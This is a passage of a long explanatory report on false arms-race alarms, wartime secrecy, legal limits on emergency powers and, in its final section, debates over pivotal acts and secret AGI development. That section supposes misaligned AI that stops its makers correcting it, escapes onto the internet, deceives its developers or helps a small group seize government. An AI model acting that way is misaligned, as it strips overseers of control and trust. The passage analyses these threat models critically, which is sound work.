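A few years earlier, American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers. A flypast at a 1955 Moscow air show had helped make the Soviet fleet look large. Belfield reports that the Soviets had only 30 M-4 jet bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93, while the American bomber fleet grew to over 2,500. He leaves out the Tu-95, a propeller-driven Soviet bomber with a longer range. American intelligence counted 85 to 100 of these by 1963, so the threat was real but smaller than officials had feared. Many of the American bombers were B-47s that the Air Force had ordered before the scare. U-2 photographs had largely ended the alarm by the late 1950s, but the United States kept the bombers.

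The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a mistaken fear outside the United States. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the American military destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history. They hid it from the other parties to the treaty and from their own citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

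The Soviet programme kept growing through the 1980s. Belfield suggests that by then many officials and institutes depended on it and shaped what the leadership believed. The case also shows that an open renunciation can achieve little against a suspicious rival, since the treaty had no inspectors and the Soviets could not confirm that the American programme was over. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet programme existed and ordered it to end.

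### When secrecy helped and fear fell short

Belfield's main cases are all false alarms, but in other cases secrecy may have helped against a real rival. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. They found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough to be used in a reactor, where it slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Szilard wanted to keep the result out of the journals, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that he thought was pure, measured much higher absorption and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German project relied instead on heavy water from Norway, and Haukelid and other saboteurs later cut off the supply.

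Scholars dispute how much difference this secret made. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought Bothe's error did a great deal to hold the Germans back. The historian Mark Walker points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had shown in 1941 that traces of boron could explain Bothe's result. Walker says army officials knew that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water. If he is right, they would have learned little from the American paper. But keeping the secret did little harm, because it kept one measurement from a wartime enemy while the people who needed the result still had it.

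An earlier attempt at secrecy had failed because it needed everyone's cooperation. In 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris not to publish measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. They published anyway, and within weeks German scientists were alerting their government that a bomb might be possible. Western physicists later stopped publishing on fission, and in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed their silence, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British research, so his letter was probably not decisive.

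Allied codebreaking is a stronger example of justified secrecy. Polish mathematicians had worked out how to read messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine, and in July 1939 they shared their methods with Britain and France. The British then read a large share of German military traffic for much of the war. If the Germans had found out, they could have changed their system. The German navy did make a change in February 1942, without having discovered the codebreaking. It added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British couldn't read most of their messages for about ten months.

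In this case there was no doubt about the enemy, one disclosure could have ruined the work, and the secret couldn't cause a disaster like the one it was meant to prevent. In the earlier inequality, secrecy added much protection and almost no danger. Harry Hinsley, a codebreaker who later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that the work shortened the war by at least two years, though nobody can test that estimate. Wartime urgency doesn't explain why the British government kept the story from the public until 1974.

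American officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its old forecast on 20 September, before news of the test had reached all its analysts. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years, partly because he thought they lacked uranium. The surprise strengthened the case for a hydrogen bomb. Truman approved work on one in January 1950, after a secret debate in which his main scientific advisory committee unanimously opposed a crash programme.

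### Belfield's lessons

Belfield draws three lessons from his two main cases. People should make sure they are really in a race, be careful when someone stresses secrecy, and not give up their power as experts too easily.

One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb and the consequences of being wrong were appalling. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Another objected that he had chosen two mistaken races and said little about cases in which people underestimated an enemy. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show that mistaken races are more common than real ones. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody can use his essay to estimate how likely the next alarm is to be false.

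The evidence against continuing these programmes is stronger than the evidence against starting them. The Manhattan Project, the American missile and bomber programmes and the Soviet biological programme all continued after the fears that had justified them had faded. These are only four cases, and each government had other reasons to carry on. But each time, the threat had become much less likely to be real, so the programme could offer less protection, while its dangers remained. Checking whether there is a race is therefore most useful if someone decides beforehand what evidence would be enough to end the programme, and if officials who don't run it judge that evidence.

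Belfield's warning about secrecy is partly right. Officials silenced Rotblat, kept military intelligence ignorant of atomic energy and withheld a list of suspected missile sites from the people assessing them. But secret satellites and a spy also disproved the missile gap. The agencies printed the Army's and Navy's doubts in the June estimate itself, although Belfield says that secrecy sidelined them. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced American superiority in a speech on 21 October 1961, a month after the new estimate, although Belfield says that the estimate's classification kept the myth alive. Gilpatric didn't reveal the satellites or the spy behind that conclusion, so the government could protect its sources without leaving the public with a false belief.

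Openness was also risky. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Belfield thinks he took Gilpatric's speech as a deliberate humiliation, which may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Belfield also describes the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October, as part of the immediate response. The speech can't fully explain the test, because Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke.

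Another reader reasonably objected to the lesson about expert influence, saying that the scientists had used their power very effectively but for the wrong goal. Belfield answered that experts could refuse to join the campaign for a race, and could leave once they learned there was no race. Rotblat's case suggests that one departure achieves little when the person leaving can't explain it. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb had much more influence than Rotblat and still lost, and some of them, including Fermi, later helped build it. Experts probably have the most influence before a programme starts, when a government still needs them to say that it is possible, but that is also when they know least about the rival.

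Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat wrote that he wasn't sure he had learned the lesson himself and couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

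## How have laws limited emergency powers, and have the limits held?

People who write constitutions aren't sure that rulers will restrain themselves in an emergency, so they try to settle beforehand who may declare one, what the government may then do and when it must stop. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *State of Emergency* that nine out of ten constitutions contain such rules, and that the earliest known ones come from the Roman Republic.

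### The Roman design

When Rome faced a danger that its ordinary officials couldn't handle, the Senate advised appointing a dictator, and one of the two consuls who normally governed the city named him. The senators who called for a dictator didn't get his powers. The dictator had a stated task, such as fighting a war or putting down a revolt. He had to step down when he finished it, or after six months at the latest, and he couldn't extend his own term.

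Romans appointed dictators dozens of times over three centuries, and none is known to have used the office to make himself ruler. Niccolò Machiavelli, writing in the sixteenth century, attributed this to the dictator's short term and inability to abolish the Senate or the other offices.

After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators for terms of up to six months, perhaps partly because their wars had moved overseas and lasted longer than that. From 121 BC the Senate dealt with unrest at home by passing a decree that urged the consuls to see that the state came to no harm. The decree had no time limit and no defined task, and it strengthened men who were already in power. The consul Lucius Opimius used the first one to crush the reformer Gaius Gracchus. Ancient writers say that about 3,000 of Gracchus's supporters died. Opimius was tried and acquitted.

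In 82 BC the general Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own army, revived the dictatorship without a time limit and gave himself the task of rewriting the constitution. He eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life in 44 BC. The old limits had depended on commanders obeying the Senate, and by then many soldiers were more loyal to the general who could reward them with land.

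### One emergency, five theories

Suppose a virus that kills a third of the people it infects appears in a capital city. The president wants to seal the city tonight and confine anyone who may be infected, without a court hearing. The constitution forbids such detention, and parliament can't meet for five days.

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that the executive should have a "prerogative" to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it", because legislatures are slow and can't foresee everything. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. But if the ruler and the people disagreed about whether an act served the public good, Locke thought no judge on earth could decide, and the people could only "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant revolt. He also thought good rulers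 posed a danger, because people let them exceed the law and worse successors then cite the precedent.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no law can describe every extreme emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide when one exists and what to do about it, and whoever can do so holds the real power. By this reasoning, if the president seals the city and the police obey her, she is sovereign whether or not the law allowed her to do it.

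A law can specify who must approve the measures and when they expire, as the Roman rules did, so the reply to Mokrosinska's similar argument also works here. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let the Reichstag, the parliament, cancel them. In July 1930 the Reichstag cancelled one, and President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decree again. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, he signed another decree suspending basic rights, which remained in force until 1945. This constitution had a particular fault, because the president could dismiss the body that was supposed to check him. These events therefore don't prove that law can't restrain emergency power, though they are often taken as proof.

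In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argues that an official who thinks an illegal act is necessary should do it, admit that it was illegal and let the public decide what happens next. The legislature might pass a law protecting her, or prosecutors might charge her. Because she can't know which, she should act only if she is sure the act is necessary. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he enlarged the army and navy without Congress's approval. He told Congress that he had taken such steps "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them, which it did.

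Gross's model keeps judges from stretching the law to fit the crisis. It also demands more of an official than Mokrosinska's idea of vindication, because she has to expose herself to punishment. But most of the people who judge the official won't be the ones she locked up, and voters outside the sealed city may ratify almost anything that kept the virus away from them. Like vindication, the model also can't work for a deep secret.

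In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposes writing the president's emergency powers into law but making them increasingly hard to renew. The executive could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could approve two months of emergency powers. Renewing them for another two months would take 60 per cent, the next two months 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. In a parliament of 300, it would take 150 members to block the first approval, but only 61 to end the emergency after six months. Ackerman also proposed giving opposition parties control of oversight committees.

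This would probably stop a president from prolonging an emergency with only her own party's votes. But if the virus was still spreading, 61 members could also end a quarantine that the other 239 rightly wanted to keep. Large majorities also don't guarantee careful scrutiny. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend a state of emergency, which lasted almost two years.

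The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think judges and legislators should mostly defer to the president. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that the executive has better information and can act faster, while judges have no special skill at weighing security against liberty in a crisis. They doubt that fear makes officials' decisions systematically worse. On their view, if a confined resident asks a judge for release on the second night, the judge should usually refuse. They accept that the government will make mistakes, but they expect judges to make at least as many.

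None of the five theories would reliably stop the president tonight. They differ mainly about what happens once parliament can meet and courts can hear cases. By then, lack of time is a weak reason to defer to the government, so Posner and Vermeule have to argue instead that the government knows more. That may well be true, but it is also why Sagar worries about letting officials control the evidence.

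### What a state may suspend

Most governments have also accepted limits by treaty. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, lets a state derogate from some of its duties, meaning suspend them for a time, under these conditions:

- A public emergency must threaten "the life of the nation".
- The government must officially proclaim the emergency. It must also promptly tell the treaty's other parties which duties it is suspending and why.
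- The measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires.
- They may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breach the state's other duties under international law.

Even in an emergency, a state may not suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It also may not punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, imprison anyone merely for failing to fulfil a contract, or deny that anyone is a person before the law.

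In 1984 a group of experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out what these conditions mean. Their Siracusa Principles are not binding, but lawyers often use them to interpret the treaty. A threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population, even if it covers only part of the territory. It must also endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone don't qualify. A government's view that its measures are necessary is not conclusive, and the legislature should review those measures promptly and regularly.

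Under these rules, the president in the example could probably restrict movement and relax some rules on detention if she announced it. But she couldn't stop detainees from going to court. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2001 that people must keep the right to have a judge review their detention, even in an emergency.

The Siracusa Principles also require each measure to address "an actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", not a merely potential one. This sensibly guards against invented threats, but like a literal reading of the *Caroline* test, it could make a government miss its last chance to act. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar article in the European Convention on Human Rights, has been more flexible, saying that a state need not wait for disaster to strike.

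### The Belmarsh judgment

After the attacks of September 2001, the British government declared an emergency and derogated from the right to liberty. A new law let the home secretary detain foreigners indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of terrorism but couldn't deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. Most of the detainees were held in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London.

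Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the law in December 2004. The attorney general had declined to ask them to read the secret evidence for an emergency. All but one accepted that there was an emergency, or at least gave the government the benefit of the doubt. Lord Hoffmann disagreed because he thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation. Britain might not have survived Hitler, he wrote, but "there is no doubt that we shall survive Al-Qaeda".

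Seven judges nevertheless ruled that the power to detain was disproportionate and discriminatory. British suspects could be just as dangerous, yet the government left them free and dealt with them in other ways. Foreign detainees could also leave prison if they went to another country, where they could presumably go on plotting. Lord Hoffmann cast the eighth vote against the government because he saw no qualifying emergency.

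The judges could tell without the secret evidence that the measure fitted the threat badly. Even when courts have to take a government's word for the danger, they can often still test whether the measure covers the people who pose it and leaves out those who don't.

The House of Lords ruling had a limited immediate effect, because British judges can't strike down an act of Parliament. Most of the detainees remained in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with curfews, electronic tags and other restrictions that could also apply to British suspects. That July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Three of the four were born in Britain, which supports the judges' view that nationality was a poor guide to the threat. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights reached much the same conclusion as the House of Lords.

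### When judges trusted secret claims

American judges had been less careful in two earlier cases that depended on facts officials controlled. In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, refused to leave. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three in December 1944, accepting the army's claim that it couldn't quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

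Justice Robert Jackson dissented because he thought judges could never properly assess a general's claim of necessity and should therefore refuse to endorse the order. He argued that a military order ends with the emergency, but a ruling that approves it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for anyone who later claims an urgent need. His reasoning is close to Gross's argument that illegal acts should remain illegal even in an emergency.

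In the early 1980s, the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga and the legal historian Peter Irons found files showing what the government had hidden. The general in charge, John DeWitt, had originally written that the army could not have told the loyal from the disloyal no matter how much time it had. War Department officials changed this passage to suggest that time had been short, and had copies of the first version burned. DeWitt had also reported illegal radio signals to enemy ships, but the FBI and the communications regulator had investigated and found no evidence of them. Justice Department lawyers tried to warn the Supreme Court in a footnote, but their superiors weakened it.

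In 1983 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge, overturned Korematsu's conviction and found that the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts, but she could not change the Supreme Court's reading of the law. The Supreme Court did not call its Korematsu decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided" until 2018, in a case where it accepted President Trump's security reasons for restricting travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

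The other case, *United States v. Reynolds*, began when a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the plane had been testing secret equipment. A trial judge offered to read the report in private and ruled for the widows when the government refused to hand it over. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1953 without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

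Judy Loether, whose father died in the crash, found the declassified report in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own instructions required, but revealed nothing important about the secret equipment. The families argued that the Air Force had deceived the court, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force's statement could mean that the report might reveal something about the bomber or its mission, which wasn't clearly false at the time.

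Courts can reasonably demand proof of deliberate fraud before they reopen a fifty-year-old case, but the Supreme Court could have avoided the question in *Reynolds* by letting the trial judge read the report. The Court still relies on *Reynolds*. It did so in 2022 when it let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the agency had.

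Posner and Vermeule could reply that two cases don't show that judges would generally do better than officials, and that judges who saw all the evidence in 1944 might still have sided with the army. They may be right, but their case for deference depends on officials honestly sharing what they know, and officials who expect a court to defer have less reason to do so.

### Counting emergencies

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tried to measure how often emergency powers do lasting damage, which famous cases can't show, using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. The first edition of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), reported that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised this to 75 per cent, the figure people usually quote. Both editions describe the same number of democracies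 over the same years, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the analysis.

The two researchers explain their original method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used democracy ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which relies on more than 3,000 country experts, to identify 54 cases in which a democracy substantially eroded or broke down. They combined these with two sources of data on declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

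An increase of 75 per cent is relative and does not show how common decline is. If, for illustration, 4 per cent of democracies began to decline in an ordinary year, 7 per cent would do so under an emergency and 93 per cent would not.

The harder problem is reverse causation, since a leader who already intends to weaken democracy may declare an emergency to do so. A civil conflict can also cause both the emergency and the decline. Controlling for wealth and inequality doesn't account for a leader's intentions. The first edition's comparison with a fever is consistent with this, since it describes emergencies as a possible symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that may make it worse.

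In Turkey, it is hard to separate the effects of emergency rule from the democratic decline that preceded it. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Erdoğan declared a three-month emergency that lasted two years. In that time his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed over 140,000 from their jobs. But he had been weakening the courts and the press for years before the coup attempt, so the emergency probably accelerated the decline. The Israel Democracy Institute reached a similar conclusion after comparing South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey.

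Natural disasters offer a better test, because governments don't create them to gain power. In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt found, to their surprise, that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is some evidence against the assumption that stronger powers save lives. It doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths, since badly governed countries may be more likely to adopt them and severity is hard to measure.

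In a chapter on why governments declare emergencies, Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when the constitution makes it easy to do so. This pattern doesn't hold for political turmoil, perhaps because a ruler who feels personally threatened cares less about how difficult the procedure is.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declared emergencies unlawful, about 13 per cent. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers or let it run past the legal maximum. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did.

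In emergencies that followed domestic events, governments were more likely to break the rules where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency, even though such rules permit more. Bjørnskov and Voigt add in their book that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency gives the executive a lot of extra power.

The pandemic gave researchers many more cases, with 99 countries under a constitutional state of emergency at the beginning of May 2020. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were now substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of violations. This reverses the earlier pattern. Autocrats may already have had all the powers they wanted, while democratic governments had to improvise lockdowns under laws written for other purposes.

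Such results also depend on what researchers count as a violation. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, note that scholars had not worked out what democratic standards require in an emergency. Some cases are clear violations under any standard. In Angola, police enforcing the lockdown killed at least seven people early in the pandemic, most of them children, according to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

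Counts of declared emergencies leave out governments that take similar powers without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a long series of presidential orders in India as undeclared rule by decree. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments use executive decrees as a substitute for states of emergency, so strict limits on declarations may be part of why leaders turn to decrees.

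### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, which the constitution allowed to end martial law by a majority vote of all its members. Yoon's proclamation banned the Assembly from meeting. Police blocked the gates, and soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Yoon ordered commanders to drag the members out before enough had gathered to vote.

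Within about three hours of the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing over the fence, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began. Yoon had no legal power to dissolve the legislature, as Hindenburg had in 1930, so he had to rely on force, which failed. The Constitutional Court later gave much of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If the troops had been more obedient, the same constitutional rule might have had no effect.

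The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. He had argued that the opposition was paralysing the state with impeachments, hostile laws and budget cuts, and said he suspected election fraud. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* shows how the judges tested each claim. The Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions during his presidency, but only two cases were still pending. The laws he complained of had not taken effect, and the disputed budget was for the following year. Even if the Assembly had abused its powers, he could have vetoed its bills or defended his officials before the court.

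Yoon also said that he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public, but the judges answered that the law does not recognise that purpose. Hong, a South Korean judge, stresses in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that there must be an actual crisis, not just a president's own sense of one. The court also criticised the opposition for failing to seek compromise.

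South Korean presidents and generals abused martial law several times between 1952 and 1980. Won (2025) observes in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that courts condemned earlier emergency decrees only after democracy had returned. In Yoon's case, courts acted within months, and criminal trials followed.

In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean* reports that the court found he had illegally used troops and police to seize legislative power and meant to rule unchecked for a considerable time. He has appealed, and prosecutors want the death penalty, though South Korea has executed nobody since 1997. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027.

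Another prison sentence, of seven years, became final in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), Yoon had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate before the declaration, then falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed it. He had also used his security service to resist arrest.

The courts have punished Yoon's ministers too. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) lists sentences of 30 years for the defence minister and 15 for the prime minister, and reports that an appeal court reduced the justice minister's 25-year sentence in October. But in September judges upheld Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge, finding that he had probably meant to hold a cabinet meeting that met the minimum requirements, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President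 Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).

The South Korean military flew drones over North Korea about two months before the declaration, and the defence ministry would not confirm the flights at the time. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court found that Yoon had used them to try to provoke North Korea (Khaleej Times, *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights*, 2026). The court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 because prosecutors had not proved that the flights harmed South Korea's military interests. Yoon's lawyers, who are appealing to the Supreme Court, say he was responding to rubbish-filled balloons sent from North Korea.

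If the High Court is right that the president provoked North Korea, the Assembly was lucky that the North didn't respond with force. Assembly members could see for themselves in December that there was no war. After a North Korean attack, they would have had to vote on a real emergency without knowing that he had provoked it.

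## How is the argument used about advanced AI?

Constitutions limit what presidents may do in an emergency, but their emergency clauses don't cover the private companies that build the most advanced AI systems, even when a company believes it is saving the world. Some people in the field worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that is at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. Such a system would be misaligned if it pursued goals its makers didn't intend. If it was also more capable than its makers, it might stop them from correcting it, and in the worst case it could kill everyone.

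Researchers disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. People who think it likely have used the risk to argue for acting alone and for building AI in secret. In 2026 the head of a leading AI company used a related fear to argue for giving outsiders access.

### One act to end the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe, has also done the most to spread the idea of a pivotal act, a single action that would permanently stop all dangerous AI projects. His usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt the world's AI chips. He uses it to show how much power such an act would need and isn't proposing it as a plan.

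In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticizes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch more or less accepts both premises but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. He had met at least a dozen people who were serious about the idea, though he says the successful AI companies did not seem to share their view.

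Critch first objects that the group wouldn't have to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch therefore denies that ordinary procedures are bound to fail.

He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will be reluctant to work with it, and its staff may suspect colleagues who have doubts. People who leave will tell rivals about the plan, and those rivals will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and take more risks to get ahead. If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure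 to use it before anyone can stop them.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning it. Their plan would rely on an AGI to design or carry out the attack, and that AGI might be deceiving them.

Readers replied that he was too hopeful about everyone else. One wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" if nobody can persuade the United Nations or anyone else to do it. On this view, people who favour pivotal acts aren't overlooking the alternative. They think it will fail. Others pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Plagues are much easier to understand than misaligned AI, and there is far less money in making viruses deadlier, yet governments hadn't banned the research. (In May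 2025 President Trump restricted federal funding for the most dangerous work, which is still a long way from a worldwide ban.)

One critic thought aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, and complained that Critch had listed the problems with that strategy without comparing its odds of success with those of the alternative. Critch answered that his critics were judging the act itself and ignoring the consequences of intending to do it.

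The comparison depends enormously on how likely one thinks the catastrophe already is. As before, p is the chance that the threat is real, q the chance that a plan averts it and r the chance that it causes a comparable disaster. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding both disasters is

(1 − p(1 − q))(1 − r)

Suppose, for illustration, that a pivotal act would work 10 per cent of the time, while persuading governments would work 0.1 per cent of the time and carry no risk of its own. Someone who thinks the threat is 95 per cent likely to be real gets these results:

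- pivotal act: (1 − 0.95 × 0.90)(1 − r) = 0.145(1 − r)
- persuasion: 1 − 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.051

For this person, the act is better even if it has a 64 per cent chance of causing the disaster, because the disaster would mostly destroy a world that would have been lost anyway. For someone who thinks the threat is 10 per cent likely, the limit on r is only about 1.1 per cent. That explains why pessimists were so unimpressed by Critch's list of problems. The case therefore depends heavily on how likely the threat is, which nobody can measure and which a close-knit group of pessimists may not be the best people to estimate.

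The calculation still leaves out Critch's main point, that every team planning to act adds to the fear and the racing, even if only one team will ever be able to act. If ten teams have such plans, all ten plans do this harm, and at most one can bring any benefit. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, since the team that most overestimates the safety of its own AI is likely to act first.

As a compromise, another reader proposed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who happen to be able to commit one should do it, because unscrupulous people will take the opportunity anyway. This avoids some of the harm of years of planning. But if the rule is public, rivals have much the same reason to be afraid, and if it is private, outsiders can't object to how the team interprets "well-meaning".

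The team's next step is also unclear. Governments could rebuild the chip factories and would probably treat the team as an enemy. To make the ban last, the team might have to hold off armies or control governments, and an AI that could do this safely may be about as hard to build as a fully aligned AGI. Yet a pivotal act was supposed to be attractive because a more limited AI could manage it. One sceptic allowed that advocates might be hiding a better plan as an information hazard, but added that an outsider must also consider whether the advocates were deluding themselves.

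In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration. Since none exists, he expects that a small group will have to act. He thinks the group should end the immediate danger but must leave the larger choices about the future to a process that represents humanity much more widely. This resembles the Roman dictator's duty to finish one task and step down. However, the Senate and a citizen army could restrain the dictator, whereas a group that could stop every AI project on Earth would be restrained mainly by its own promise to leave those choices to others.

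### Building in secret

A company can also act in secret without planning to attack anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that AI companies will develop AGI in secret by default. He guesses that companies usually announce a major new capability three to nine months after developing it. With AGI, he expects company leaders to wait longer and meanwhile use the system to build even better ones. He thinks they will worry about a public backlash and about competitors, and may privately worry that someone will shut them down.

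In that situation a few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would have to settle, for example, whether the AI may lie for the greater good, whom it should obey if the company and the government disagree, and whether to pay for an expensive redesign that might let people monitor its thoughts. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned system that they believed was aligned.

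If the same few people did align the AI, they would have unprecedented power and could use the AI to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid one.

He expects them to tell the president in order to protect the project, not to allow oversight. A president who first learned of the project when an employee exposed it might close it down, but one who had already approved it would think the employee was a traitor. An official who joins a secret early can therefore end up protecting it, which is a reason to give oversight to someone who isn't also running the project.

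Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will probably use spies to find out what is happening, as Stalin did with the Manhattan Project. Secrecy would then mainly keep this information from the American public and most scientists.

He thinks companies should keep some things secret, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which someone needs to run a copy), so that terrorists can't get them. But companies should reveal what their best internal systems can do and publish a safety case, a document explaining why they think they aren't endangering people. He would also have them give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models and let employees criticise the safety case in public without vetting what they say. He thinks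 this could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

That range is a guess, and he admits that the same small, biased group would still make the final decisions. Some of the openness would also be risky, because ten thousand users are harder to watch than fifty, and rivals can learn from a published test score which line of research has worked. But the proposal discloses most of what critics need without releasing what a thief would want, and it is hard to see what emergency would require the opposite.

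The usual rules may also start to apply too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that oversight tends to focus on released models, though a company may first use its most capable model internally. If that model speeds up the company's research, the danger could grow before outsiders have a product to examine.

Even released models have not always come with the promised information. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety testing, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that normally reports such results. Transformer doesn't say that either company claimed an emergency, so it seems that companies can fall behind on disclosure without one.

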